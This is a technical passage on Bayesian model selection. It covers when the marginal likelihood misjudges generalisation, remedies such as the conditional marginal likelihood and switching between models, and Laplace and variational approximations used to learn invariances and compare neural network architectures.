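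When Lotfi and colleagues gave the order-9 model a prior that shrank as 1/d², its final fit barely changed, but its marginal likelihood rose to about that of the order-3 model. It also predicted well from both small and large datasets. They conclude that the common advice to use small models for small datasets is wrong, because a flexible model with a sensible prior can do well whatever the size of the dataset.

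van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this pattern the catch-up phenomenon. Their example uses the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the previous character, and the other uses the previous two. With 80 distinct characters, say, the first model would have about 6,000 free probabilities to learn and the second about 500,000.

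For roughly the first 100,000 characters, the simpler model predicts better and builds up a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that, the larger model predicts better, but its total doesn't catch up until about character 310,000. Over those 210,000 characters, the larger model therefore predicts better by an average of about 0.19 bits per character, while the marginal likelihood still favours the simpler model.

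Averaging over the two models, the usual Bayesian alternative to choosing one, does not help, because the weights depend on the models' totals. Between characters 100,000 and 310,000, the average predicts almost exactly like the simpler model. With equal prior odds, the average's total is never more than 1 bit worse than the better of the two, but a forecaster who switched from the simpler model to the other at character 100,000 would have saved about 40,000 bits by the time the totals met.

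Van Erven and colleagues chose crude models for this illustration, and much better ones exist for English text. But they argue that the pattern is common, because a model with more parameters usually needs more data before it predicts well. It can occur even when one of the candidate models is exactly true, if a smaller model is close to the truth.

### When the prior copies the data

The marginal likelihood guards against overfitting only for the quantities it averages over, not for hyperparameters chosen by maximising it. In the two-point example, if the modeller can set the prior mean at each input and shrink the prior variance to zero, the marginal likelihood is highest when the variance is zero and the prior mean is 1.0 at x = −1 and 0.9 at x = +1. The log marginal likelihood is then 0.465, the same as the unconstrained model's maximum log likelihood. The posterior equals the prior,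 so the KL divergence between them is zero and there is no complexity penalty.

Lotfi and colleagues produced a realistic version of this failure. They drew 100 evenly spaced points from a Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 0.75, then fitted two models to the first 50 points by maximising the marginal likelihood. One was a Gaussian process with a constant mean. The other used a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units each as its mean function. The network's weights, about 2,700 in total, all count as hyperparameters here.

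On the other 50 points, the ordinary process made rough predictions, but its uncertainty was reasonable. The process with the network mean made wrong predictions with very high confidence. Its prior had concentrated on a function that fitted the first 50 points, so conditioning on those points barely changed it. This prior is a learned version of MacKay's "Sure Thing" hypothesis.

People sometimes treat a Bayesian method as safe by default. Lotfi and colleagues quote a 2017 paper by Iwata and Ghahramani that proposed a similar model and argued that it could help reduce overfitting because it was Bayesian. Lotfi and colleagues also question MacKay's advice to look for new model structures with a higher marginal likelihood when marginal likelihood and test performance disagree. Such a disagreement may well reveal a bad assumption, but a wide enough search will eventually find a prior that copies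 the data.

Overfitting the hyperparameters can also produce functions that are too smooth. If we could choose any covariance matrix for the observations, yyᵀ would maximise the marginal likelihood, but it allows only multiples of the observed dataset. A long lengthscale brings the kernel matrix closer to this degenerate form. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 datasets from a Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 4 and found that maximising the marginal likelihood consistently overestimated the lengthscale, particularly with fewer than 20 observations. The bias disappeared as the number of observations grew.

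### When a good solution is too expensive to reach

Underfitting can also occur without overfitted hyperparameters, because a model may have to include many bad parameter settings to give a good one reasonable prior probability. Lotfi and colleagues describe a prior centred on zero whose width the modeller must choose. The best parameters are far from zero, some mediocre ones are close to it, and those in between fit badly. The marginal likelihood may then favour a narrow prior that practically excludes the best solution.

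For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w, and its likelihood has two equally narrow peaks, at w = 1 and w = 10. Each observation favours w = 10 by 0.05 nats on average, so after 32 observations the peak at 10 is about five times as high. We compare two Gaussian priors, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The narrow prior has a density of 0.242 at w = 1 and practically zero at w = 10. The wide prior has a density of 0.040 at w = 1 and 0.024 at w = 10.

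The marginal likelihoods are proportional to 0.242 for the narrow prior and 0.040 + 5 × 0.024 = 0.16 for the wide one, so the marginal likelihood favors the narrow prior. But the posterior from the wide prior puts about 75% of its probability on the better peak, while the posterior from the narrow prior puts almost none there. The wide prior has the higher marginal likelihood after about 43 observations, when the better peak is more than eight times as high as the other. Lotfi and colleagues also expect this kind of underfitting to disappear with more data.

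### Testing a prior or choosing a trained model

Lotfi and colleagues attribute these failures to confusing two tasks. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, but someone choosing between trained models wants to know how probable new data are under the posterior.

Their example of the first task is the orbit of Mercury, whose irregularities puzzled astronomers in the early twentieth century. The proposed causes included an undiscovered planet, orbital debris and a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity matched the observed orbit and could not have explained other possible orbits. Jefferys and Berger calculated in 1991 that the theory had a significantly higher marginal likelihood than the alternatives. This comparison tested general relativity as stated in advance, not a version trained on the orbit.

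On this view, the marginal likelihood should be sensitive to the prior, because it is a score for priors. The mistake is to use that score to predict how a trained model will perform. Lotfi and colleagues add that a good prior would make the problem less severe, but that people usually compare models because they don't know which prior is reasonable.

The distinction is useful, but Lotfi and colleagues overstate it when they call the two questions entirely different. Every term in the marginal likelihood after the first scores a posterior on data it was not trained on. The scores of posteriors trained on little data should count more when predictions are needed early. They matter a great deal to a doctor treating the first patients with a new disease, but hardly at all to someone who will train on a million examples before making any predictions.

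*Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón et al., 2026) notes that the prior implicitly defines the kind of complexity that the marginal likelihood penalises, and that this may not suit the task. The paper's method trains a neural network to infer which components a scientific model should contain. Each component has a prior probability λ of being present, and the user can change λ without retraining. With λ = 0.1, for example, each extra component lowers the log prior odds by 2.2 nats.

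In one of their illustrations, the true curve had two components. The method produced an equation with two components when λ was low and nine when λ was high. Both equations fitted the observed range, but beyond it the more complex models strayed further and became more uncertain. λ makes the preference for simplicity visible and easy to adjust, but the user must still choose its value. It also changes only the prior odds between models, so a very wide prior on a component's own parameters would still count against that component.

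### Leaving out the early terms

If the early terms cause the trouble, we can leave them out. The conditional marginal likelihood starts scoring at observation m, after the model has learned from the first m − 1:

log p(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, M) = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M), for i = m, …, n

In the two-point example with m = 2, the symmetric model with the wide prior scores −0.139 and the unconstrained model scores −1.335, so the better predictor now has the higher score.

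Fong and Holmes propose the same idea, framed as cross-validation after a "preparatory" training phase. They observe that a tenth of the terms in the marginal likelihood come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. They suggest training on 10% or 50% of the data before scoring begins, and reporting the omitted terms separately as an assessment of the prior. Their score has the same form as the intrinsic Bayes factor, which Berger and Pericchi introduced in 1996 for priors so wide that they do not integrate to one. Such priors leave the ordinary marginal likelihood defined only up to an arbitrary constant.

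Fong and Holmes tested their version by comparing polynomials of degree 0, 1 and 2 on 100 observations generated from a straight line with intercept 1, slope 0.5 and noise variance 1. They fixed the intercept's prior standard deviation at 100 and varied the prior variance of the other coefficients. They rescaled the conditional scores to 100 observations to make all the columns comparable.

| Prior variance | Degree | Log marginal likelihood | Conditional, after 10 observations | Conditional, after 50 | Conditional, after 90 |
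|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.21 | −153.06 |
| 1 | 1 | −156.26 | −150.77 | −149.66 | −149.34 |
| 1 | 2 | −157.80 | −151.90 | −150.04 | −149.50 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.21 | −153.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 | −160.81 | −150.91 | −149.68 | −149.35 |
| 10,000 | 2 | −166.93 | −152.30 | −150.08 | −149.53 |

The marginal likelihood correctly picks the straight line when the prior variance is 1, but when the variance is 10,000 it picks the constant, which scores −158.82 against the line's −160.81. The wider prior lowers the straight line's score by 4.55 nats, close to the 4.61 expected from a hundredfold increase in the prior standard deviation of one coefficient. It lowers the quadratic's score by 9.13 nats, about twice as much. The conditional score picks the straight line in every case, and ten preparatory observations are enough to remove most of the prior's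 effect.

The later scoring begins, however, the more the conditional score shares leave-one-out cross-validation's tendency to favour larger models. In the table, with the wide prior, the straight line's lead over the quadratic falls from 1.39 nats after ten preparatory observations to 0.40 after 50 and 0.18 after 90. The modeller therefore has to choose m, and a very small or very large value is risky.

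Lotfi and colleagues applied a conditional score to the Fourier models, starting at the 85th of the 100 observations and averaging over 200 random orders. They report 11.45 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9, which reverses the ranking. The second figure is probably a slip, since it equals order 9's full log marginal likelihood. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, no prediction can score above 1.384 nats, so sixteen predictions can total at most 22.1. A forecaster who knew the true function would average a total of about 14. The paper's appendix gives no other figure but confirms that order 9 had one of the best conditional scores, and the learning curves are consistent with this. The true margin was probably a few nats rather than the seventeen implied by the reported scores.

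Leaving out the early terms also makes the calculation easier. If we estimate the full marginal likelihood by drawing parameters from the prior, hardly any draws fit the data. Draws from the posterior after m − 1 observations fit much better. However, the score now depends on which observations come first, so we have to average over several orders to reduce that dependence.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained their most practical results in deep kernel learning, where a neural network transforms the inputs to a Gaussian process kernel. Training such a network by marginal likelihood means setting thousands of hyperparameters. They instead maximised the conditional probability of the last 10% of the training data given the first 90%. This improved test performance on small regression datasets, though the advantage shrank as the datasets grew. It also helped when they trained on one set of handwritten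 characters and tested on another.

The PAC-Bayes bounds give some theoretical support for the conditional marginal likelihood. A posterior learned from the first m − 1 observations is independent of the rest, so it can serve as the prior in a bound computed from the remaining n − m + 1. The conditional marginal likelihood then replaces the full one in the bound. These bounds are often tighter than any that use a prior chosen without data.

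Maximising the conditional score can still overfit the hyperparameters, because the optimiser uses the later observations and a flexible enough mean function can copy those too. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the conditional score shares the bias towards long lengthscales.

### Why the conditional score can fail too

Kirsch objects that the conditional marginal likelihood is still a joint score, so it does not quite measure what the modeller wants. A validation score is computed by training the model once and predicting each held-out observation separately. The conditional marginal likelihood instead updates the model on each held-out observation before predicting the next, so it averages over several training-set sizes, all smaller than the full dataset.

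Kirsch distinguishes prior-data conflict, in which the prior is inconsistent with the data, from misspecification, in which no parameter setting describes the true process. A conflicting prior mostly harms early predictions, whereas misspecification limits how good the predictions can ever become. If the model with the worse prior has the better structure, an average over part of the learning curve can still choose the wrong model. Kirsch demonstrates this with a simple binary regression task.

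Suppose a rigid model loses 0.70 nats on every observation, while a flexible model loses 0.60 + 10/i nats on the i-th, roughly as a regular model with 20 parameters would. The flexible model predicts better from the 101st observation onwards. The table compares them after 120 observations.

| Average loss over | Rigid model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 observations | 0.700 | 1.047 |
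| The last 60 | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| The last 12 | 0.700 | 0.687 |
| Observation 121 alone | 0.700 | 0.683 |

The marginal likelihood corresponds to the first row and favours the rigid model, as it will until there are about 715 observations. Leaving the first half of the observations out of the score does not change the choice. Leaving out the first 90% does, but the flexible model then leads by only 0.15 nats in total over the last twelve observations, which chance could easily reverse. Starting the score later makes it a better measure of how well the models predict after seeing most of the data, but also makes it noisier.

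Lotfi and colleagues accept that their score resembles cross-validation, and defend it as a convenient way to learn many hyperparameters by gradient. That defence is reasonable for deep kernel learning, but it does not answer Kirsch's point about choosing between models with limited data. In a 2024 post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, Kirsch also challenges the assumptions and evaluation behind the conditional score, especially its usefulness in deep learning. The dispute is partly about how the scores rank image classifiers and partly about whether models that train faster have higher marginal likelihoods.

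### Switching between models

van Erven and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps every observation in the total. Ordinary Bayesian averaging puts a prior on models, which assumes that one of them is best at all sample sizes. Their "switch distribution" instead puts a prior on sequences of models. One such sequence might use the simple model for the first 100,000 observations and the larger one from then on. Bayes' rule then weights the sequences by how well they have predicted, and the modeller selects the model most likely to be in use for the next observation.

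Allowing for switches adds few bits. One prior they suggest gives a switch at time t a probability of 1/(t(t + 1)). For a switch at character 100,000 of *Dorian Gray*, that adds about 33 bits, plus a few more to specify the models and the number of switches, whereas switching could save 40,000 bits. In their experiment, the switch distribution began to predict like the larger model almost as soon as that model predicted better. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of observations times the number of models.

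The switch distribution is itself a Bayesian model with a marginal likelihood, so the product rule still applies. This suggests that the catch-up phenomenon comes from assuming a single best model, not from summing log scores. However, the total now depends on the order of the observations, because reordering them changes which data come before the switch. Switching also doesn't help a model that would never have predicted well.

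It also bears on an old dilemma in statistics, whether to select models with the BIC or the Akaike information criterion (AIC). AIC subtracts one nat per parameter from the maximum log likelihood, usually a smaller penalty than the BIC's. If one of the candidates is true, the BIC and Bayes factors usually select it given enough data, while AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation may not. If no candidate is true but ever larger models approximate the truth, predictions from AIC and leave-one-out often converge at the best possible rate, while those from Bayes factors may be slower by a factor of order log n. Van Erven and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the catch-up phenomenon.

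They prove that, under suitable conditions, switching finds a true model and also achieves the best rate in several problems, including density estimation with histograms. For regression, they prove this only in special cases. A theorem Yang published in 2005 had seemed to rule out doing both. They suspect the two results are compatible because their own adds up the errors over all sample sizes for one fixed truth, whereas Yang's lets the worst-case truth differ at each sample size. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* is more cautious. It describes the dilemma as "almost" solved, with switching within a factor of order log log n of the best predictions.

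### When every model is wrong

Enough data will correct a bad prior, unless the prior excludes the right answer. *Checking for prior-data conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) contrasts this with a wrong sampling model, such as Gaussian noise for data with frequent outliers, which can be fixed only by changing the model. If all the candidates are wrong, the marginal likelihood still tends to favour the one with the lowest log loss given enough data, but the comparison can look far more certain than it should.

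Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. One model fixes the mean at 0.2 and the other at −0.2, and both have the correct variance. The models are equally wrong, and neither has any parameters to learn. The log Bayes factor between them is 0.4 times the sum of the observations, so its standard deviation after 1,000 observations is 12.6 nats. A deviation of one standard deviation gives a Bayes factor of about 300,000, and it is equally likely to favour either model. If the data had a standard deviation of 2 while the models still assumed 1, the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor would double.

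*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues) documents this problem in two prominent applications, one in economics and one in neuroscience. The posterior often concentrates on a single model when other measures of fit do not strongly favor any one model, and a moderate change in the data can move it to a different model. The paper derives the sampling variance of the Bayes factor in linear regression and finds that overconfidence is likely when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, have many degrees of freedom that they do not share, or underestimate how variable the data are.

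Combining such models can work better than choosing one. In the example above, each model's expected loss exceeds that of the true distribution by 0.02 nats per observation, while an equal mixture of the two exceeds it by less than 0.001. Bayesian averaging would soon give nearly all the weight to whichever model was ahead by chance. Stacking would keep both, because the mixture predicts better. Discussing the work on overconfidence, Gelman says that stacking seems to work much better than Bayesian averaging for a discrete set of models, although ordinary Bayesian inference usually works well for continuous parameters. He regards the lack of a single method for both as a major open problem, since a discrete set of models can often be embedded in a continuous one.

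When the models are wrong, which one predicts worse also depends on how the modeller measures prediction. Suppose one model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 but the model assumes 0.3, and another's have a standard deviation of 1.5, which that model assumes correctly. The average log losses are about 5.3 and 1.8 nats, so the marginal likelihood will favour the second model however much data there are. That choice suits someone who needs accurate probabilities, but someone who needs only the best single guess should prefer the first model, because its average squared error is less than half as large.

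## Does it work for neural networks, where it can only be approximated?

Researchers have used approximate marginal likelihoods to learn invariances and regularisation strengths in neural networks, often improving test accuracy without a validation set. The approximations are less dependable for comparing architectures, because their errors vary between networks and can exceed the differences in marginal likelihood between them. Nobody can compute the exact value for a realistic network, so it is often unclear whether a bad choice comes from the marginal likelihood itself or from the approximation.

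### Why the integral is out of reach

Averaging over a thousand weights on a grid with only ten values per weight would require 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points. Sampling from the prior is also impractical. If the KL divergence from prior to posterior is 1,000 nats, roughly one prior draw in 10⁴³⁴ lands where the posterior has most of its probability.

Annealed importance sampling moves from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions. Lotfi and colleagues note that it typically needs gradients over the full dataset, and that such methods generally give no gradient with respect to the hyperparameters. These limitations make them impractical for tuning a network with millions of weights.

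### The Laplace approximation

MacKay's early work on neural networks used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the integrand with a Gaussian shape that has a known integral. Let w* be the weights at a peak of the posterior. Let H be the Hessian at that point, the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(y, w | M). Near the peak,

log p(y, w | M) ≈ log p(y, w* | M) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

There is no first-order term because the slope at a peak is zero. Integrating over w gives

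log p(y | M) ≈ log p(y | w*, M) + log p(w* | M) − ½ log |H/2π|

The first term measures the fit and the second is the log prior density. Their sum is the usual regularised training objective, up to a constant and a change of sign. The third term measures the width of the peak. The last two terms add up to the logarithm of the Occam factor.

Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision δ, the inverse of its variance. The prior's normalising constant then combines with the log-determinant:

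log p(y | M) ≈ log p(y | w*, M) − ½δ‖w*‖² − ½ Σⱼ log(1 + cⱼ/δ)

Here the cⱼ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the negative log likelihood, and each measures how strongly the data determine one direction in weight space. A direction with cⱼ = 0 adds no penalty, while one with cⱼ = 99δ adds 2.3 nats. The log-determinant also prevents the failure of joint maximisation described earlier, in which the prior density grew without limit as the prior's variance shrank.

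The Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, about four terabytes at 32 bits each. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, therefore combined the Laplace approximation with cheaper estimates of the Hessian. One of these is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix:

Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ

The Jacobian Jₙ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on the nth example with respect to the weights, and Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This treats the outputs as linear in the weights near w*.

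Even this matrix is usually too large to store. The Kronecker-factored approximation, or KFAC, ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's block from two smaller matrices. For a layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, KFAC stores two million numbers instead of 10¹². A diagonal approximation ignores all interactions between weights.

The procedure trains the weights as usual but pauses every few passes through the data to adjust the hyperparameters by gradient ascent on the Laplace estimate. The hyperparameters typically include a separate prior precision for each layer. With KFAC and an update every ten passes, training took about twice as long as a single ordinary run. The formula assumes that the weights are at a peak, which isn't true midway through training, but the procedure worked well in most experiments.

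### Why the log-determinant favours an invariant network

We can make a network f approximately invariant by averaging its outputs over transformed copies of each input, as with Gaussian processes. The Jacobian of the averaged network is the average of the Jacobians at the copies. Immer and colleagues (2022) used this to extend the Laplace approximation to invariant networks.

Averaging usually reduces the penalty, for two reasons. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so their average is shorter than they are. Averaging also gives similar Jacobians to inputs related by a transformation, so the data determine fewer separate directions in weight space.

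In the two-point example, let the weights be g(−1) and g(+1), with a prior precision of 1. The unconstrained model has Jacobians (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its curvature eigenvalues are both 10. Averaging over the reflection gives the Jacobian (½, ½) at both inputs, and the eigenvalues become 10 and 0. One eigenvalue is zero because raising g(−1) and lowering g(+1) by the same amount leaves the averaged function unchanged.

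| Model | Fit at w* | Weight penalty | Log-determinant penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.390 | −0.748 | −2.398 | −2.756 |
| Averaged over the reflection | 0.365 | −0.746 | −1.199 | −1.580 |

The averaged model fits slightly worse, but its log-determinant penalty is half as large. These totals are exact, because the posterior of a linear model with Gaussian noise is Gaussian. The averaged model is the earlier symmetric model with a prior variance of ½ instead of 1, so its total is not −1.512. If the second observation had been −0.9, the averaged model's total would have been −9.76, so the estimate also penalises a false invariance.

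Ordinary data augmentation does not reduce the penalty in this way. It averages the network's losses on the transformed copies, not its outputs, so it also averages the curvature matrices of those losses. In this example, both eigenvalues would stay at 10.

To learn the range of transformations η, we need the gradient of the log-determinant:

∂ log |H| / ∂η = tr(H⁻¹ ∂H/∂η)

Automatic differentiation of the log-determinant would require storing the computations for the whole dataset. Immer and colleagues instead accumulate H and its derivative in batches. They also approximate the average of Kronecker products by a product of averages. This approximation keeps memory use manageable but is exact only for linear models.

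### What variational and last-layer methods leave out

For neural networks, the approximate posterior q in the evidence lower bound is often a Gaussian that is centered on one peak and treats the weights as independent. The bound uses the average fit over a region instead of the curvature at a single point, which can help when the posterior has an irregular shape. But it leaves out other peaks and any correlations that q cannot represent.

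Ignoring correlations between weights can bias the comparison against an invariant model. In the two-point example, the data constrain only the sum of the averaged model's weights, so the weights are strongly correlated in the posterior. The best independent Gaussian gives a bound of −2.173, which is 0.593 nats too low. The bound is exact for the unconstrained model because its weights are independent in the posterior. The averaged model's lead falls from 1.176 nats to 0.583 as a result.

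A diagonal Laplace approximation makes the same error here. This may help explain why Immer and colleagues found in 2021 that diagonal approximations were often good enough for choosing regularisation strengths, but found in 2022 that they worked less well for choosing invariances.

Last-layer methods compute a marginal likelihood for the final layer only and treat all earlier weights as hyperparameters. *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (Schwöbel, Ober and colleagues, 2022) replaces the final layer of a network with an invariant Gaussian process. This approximates the marginal likelihood accurately for that layer but puts no complexity penalty on the layers below.

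Training the network together with the Gaussian process and its invariances led the network to map all the training images of a class to nearly the same features, whatever their orientation. A simple final layer could then separate the classes with a small penalty, so rotational invariance could hardly improve the score. Training the network first by maximum likelihood, then alternating between updates to the network and updates to the other two, avoided this problem. But this procedure used validation data to decide when to alternate, which gives up part of the method's advantage.

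### One peak among many

A Laplace estimate includes only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate this problem using observations x drawn from a Gaussian with mean sin w and variance 1, where w has a uniform prior between −a and a. Since sine repeats every 2π, widening the prior adds values of w that fit the data equally well.

Suppose 100 observations have an average of 0.5. The table gives each log marginal likelihood relative to the maximum log likelihood.

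| Prior half-width a | Number of peaks | Exact value | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 2 | −2.37 | −3.08 |
| 10π | 20 | −2.37 | −5.38 |
| 100π | 200 | −2.37 | −7.68 |
| 1,000π | 2,000 | −2.37 | −9.99 |

The exact value stays the same because the number of peaks grows in proportion to the prior's width. The Laplace estimate keeps falling by log a because it divides the volume of a single peak by a growing prior volume. Choosing the prior's width by this estimate would make the prior too narrow.

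All four priors give sin w the same distribution, so the models make identical predictions and have identical learning curves. The differences between their Laplace estimates therefore reflect no difference in predictive loss. With the widest prior, the estimate is about 1/2,000 of the true probability for most datasets, so its values over all possible datasets add up to much less than one. The exact marginal likelihood is informative about generalisation because it measures how well a model predicts each data point from the earlier ones, and an approximation can lose this property.

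We can still approximate a sequential term by subtracting one Laplace estimate from the next. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's own prediction, using the changes in the log likelihood, the log prior and the log-determinant when that prediction is added to the data. The paper uses the result to measure uncertainty in regression, not to select models. In the sine example, once the peaks are well separated, the missing factor is nearly the same before and after a new observation, so it nearly cancels when we subtract. The error is in the early terms of the sequence, which the conditional marginal likelihood leaves out.

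Real networks have many equivalent peaks too. If we relabel the hidden units in a layer along with their weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 50 units therefore has up to 50! equivalent peaks, and including only one of them lowers the log estimate by as much as 148 nats. For 100 units it is 364 nats, so a comparison of the two widths could be wrong by more than 200 nats from relabelling alone. We can correct for this by counting the equivalent peaks, but we can't correct for peaks that represent different functions in the same way.

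### Learning invariances in networks

Schwöbel and colleagues tested their last-layer method on 12,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits. It learned an almost complete range of rotations and reached 98.96% test accuracy, compared with 93.87% for the same kind of model without invariance. On ordinary digits, it nearly matched a standard network trained on the full dataset while using only 1,250 training examples. On scans of lymph nodes, learned rotations raised accuracy from 80.18% to 81.71%, though an earlier network with built-in 90° rotations had reached 89.8%.

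The method failed on CIFAR-10. An experiment to find out why used ResNets, networks with shortcut connections between layers, trained with different amounts of augmentation. Gaussian processes were then fitted to the resulting features. Adding invariance to the final layer helped only if the network had already adapted to that invariance. The lower layers therefore need to change along with the invariance, but training everything together brings back the overfitting.

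van der Ouderaa and van der Wilk (2022), in *Learning Invariant Weights in Neural Networks*, used an evidence lower bound for networks with one hidden layer. Their distribution q covered the output weights and allowed correlations among the weights for each class. They first kept the hidden layer fixed at random values, which makes the network resemble a Gaussian process and the bound fairly tight. The table gives test accuracy, with the bound in nats per image in brackets.

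| Rotation range in the model | Digits rotated up to 180° | Digits rotated up to 90° | Original digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5° | 79.29% (−1.07) | 86.71% (−0.80) | 96.00% (−0.36) |
| ±45° | 87.35% (−0.63) | 91.13% (−0.49) | 95.93% (−0.26) |
| ±90° | 90.33% (−0.52) | 91.69% (−0.44) | 94.69% (−0.30) |
| ±135° | 91.19% (−0.45) | 91.04% (−0.45) | 92.13% (−0.36) |
| ±175° | 91.57% (−0.43) | 90.47% (−0.47) | 90.97% (−0.45) |
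| Learned | 91.72% (−0.43) | 92.34% (−0.42) | 96.40% (−0.26) |

Among the fixed ranges, the model with the highest bound is also the most accurate on both rotated datasets. On the original digits, the bound is highest at ±45°, where accuracy is only 0.07 percentage points below the best. The network did not learn the rotations when q was replaced with a single setting of the weights and the network was trained on the ordinary classification loss, which is consistent with the nesting argument.

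When they also trained the hidden layer, learning rotations raised accuracy on fully rotated digits from 90.35% to 98.05%. On fully rotated CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy only from 41.24% to 46.04%. Starting values could also matter, since a model that started with a range of 175° did not recover the right range on the partly rotated digits. They left open whether the bound would stay tight enough in deeper networks.

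Immer and colleagues (2022) did learn invariances in deeper networks. They started with no invariance and learned six ranges, for horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling in two directions, and shear. They compared this with a network without learned invariances and with the method of Benton and colleagues, which rewards wider ranges directly. The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet, averaged over three runs.

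| Version of CIFAR-10 | No learned invariance | Benton and colleagues | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rotated | 54.16% | 75.40% | 79.50% |
| Partly rotated | 59.90% | 74.76% | 77.71% |
| Shifted | 69.65% | 73.71% | 79.21% |
| Scaled | 66.06% | 72.07% | 76.03% |
| Original | 74.13% | 79.03% | 84.19% |

On the fully rotated images, the Laplace method needed a tenth of the data to match the final accuracy of the network without learned invariances. With a wider ResNet on the original images, it raised accuracy from 85.17% to 91.98%. The network without learned invariances also had its prior tuned by marginal likelihood, so the gain over it comes from learning the invariances. The comparison with Benton and colleagues' method is harder to interpret, because that method used a fixed weight penalty while the Laplace method tuned its own.

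The method sometimes learned the wrong transformation. On scaled CIFAR-10 images, some networks became invariant to shifts instead of scaling. The images had been scaled equally in both directions, but the method drew the horizontal and vertical scales independently, so it could not represent only equal scaling. A better approximation to the marginal likelihood would not fix this, because the right invariance was not among the candidates.

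### Choosing an architecture

Immer and colleagues (2021) also used the Laplace estimate to rank architectures. They trained about forty networks on each dataset, learning a separate prior precision for each layer, and scored them with a diagonal approximation. For CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, they compared convolutional networks and ResNets with widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110.

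On both datasets, the Spearman rank correlation between the estimate and test accuracy was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. But on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, it was 0.69. The results suggest that the estimate often ranked a much smaller network above a slightly more accurate one.

The rankings were more trustworthy than the values. For one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, KFAC gave a log marginal likelihood of −0.967 nats per training image, and the diagonal approximation gave −1.359. The two estimates came from separate training runs with almost equal test accuracies, 80.5% and 80.2%. Over 50,000 images, the difference is about 19,600 nats. We therefore cannot treat differences between these estimates as log Bayes factors, and should compare only networks scored with the same approximation.

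The Laplace procedure matched or beat cross-validation on six of eight small regression datasets, but a more detailed approximation was not always better. On the yacht dataset, one of the other two, the full Gauss–Newton matrix gave a test loss of 5.89 nats per observation, compared with 1.48 for the coarser KFAC approximation and 1.01 for the best cross-validated method.

Lotfi and colleagues repeated the architecture comparison with 25 convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but first gave every weight the same fixed prior precision. At a precision of 100, the Laplace estimate was positively correlated with test accuracy. The correlation became increasingly negative as they lowered the precision to 0.1 and 0.001, although the accuracies barely changed.

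The formula for the Laplace estimate shows how this can happen. Lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 adds up to ½ log 100,000 = 5.8 nats to the penalty for each direction that the data determine. A network with 100,000 more such directions than another could therefore lose up to 576,000 more nats, or 11.5 per image on a dataset of 50,000. A network that guesses at random among 100 classes loses only 4.6 nats per image, so the penalty can outweigh any difference in fit.

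When Lotfi and colleagues learned a separate precision for each layer, as in the original study, the correlation between the marginal likelihood and accuracy became positive again. When they learned one precision for the whole network, the correlation was positive across all the architectures but negative among the convolutional networks alone. They object that there is no rule for how many hyperparameters to optimise before trusting the ranking. In the same experiments, the conditional marginal likelihood was positively correlated with accuracy at both high and low fixed precisions, though the largest convolutional networks were outliers.

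Their results refute the general claim that it is enough to choose the trained network with the higher estimate. They are weaker evidence against the original procedure, which never fixed the prior precision at 0.001. That value gives each weight a prior standard deviation of about 32, and the exact marginal likelihood might also heavily penalise a prior that wide. The experiment therefore can't separate the prior's effect on the marginal likelihood from errors in the Laplace approximation.

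### Newer approximations and software

The early methods needed a pass through the entire dataset for each hyperparameter gradient. Immer, Van Der Ouderaa and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels*, derived lower bounds on the approximate marginal likelihood that work with small batches of data. The bounds use the neural tangent kernel, which contains the inner products between the Jacobians of different examples. A user can choose a looser bound to reduce computation. The method made hyperparameter learning considerably faster.

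The trade-off can affect what the estimate measures. Ignoring the covariances between batches gives a simple lower bound, because it can only increase the determinant. In the two-point example with one observation per batch, all three original models would have a determinant of 1.21, so the bound would not include the symmetric model's advantage from using y₁ to predict y₂. Larger batches keep more of the information that one observation gives about another.

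Software has made Laplace methods easier to use. The PyTorch package laplace-torch grew out of Immer and colleagues' code for the 2021 paper. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar package for the JAX numerical library, designed so that researchers can replace individual parts.

Weber and colleagues fitted a network to noisy samples of a sine wave and tuned its prior precision, and sometimes the noise level, using either the marginal likelihood or predictive loss directly. Across sixteen combinations of approximation and tuning method, direct tuning gave the lower loss in nine and the marginal likelihood in seven. They say that direct tuning often predicts better, while the marginal likelihood takes less computation. Their example illustrates the software and is too small to show which approach is better in general.

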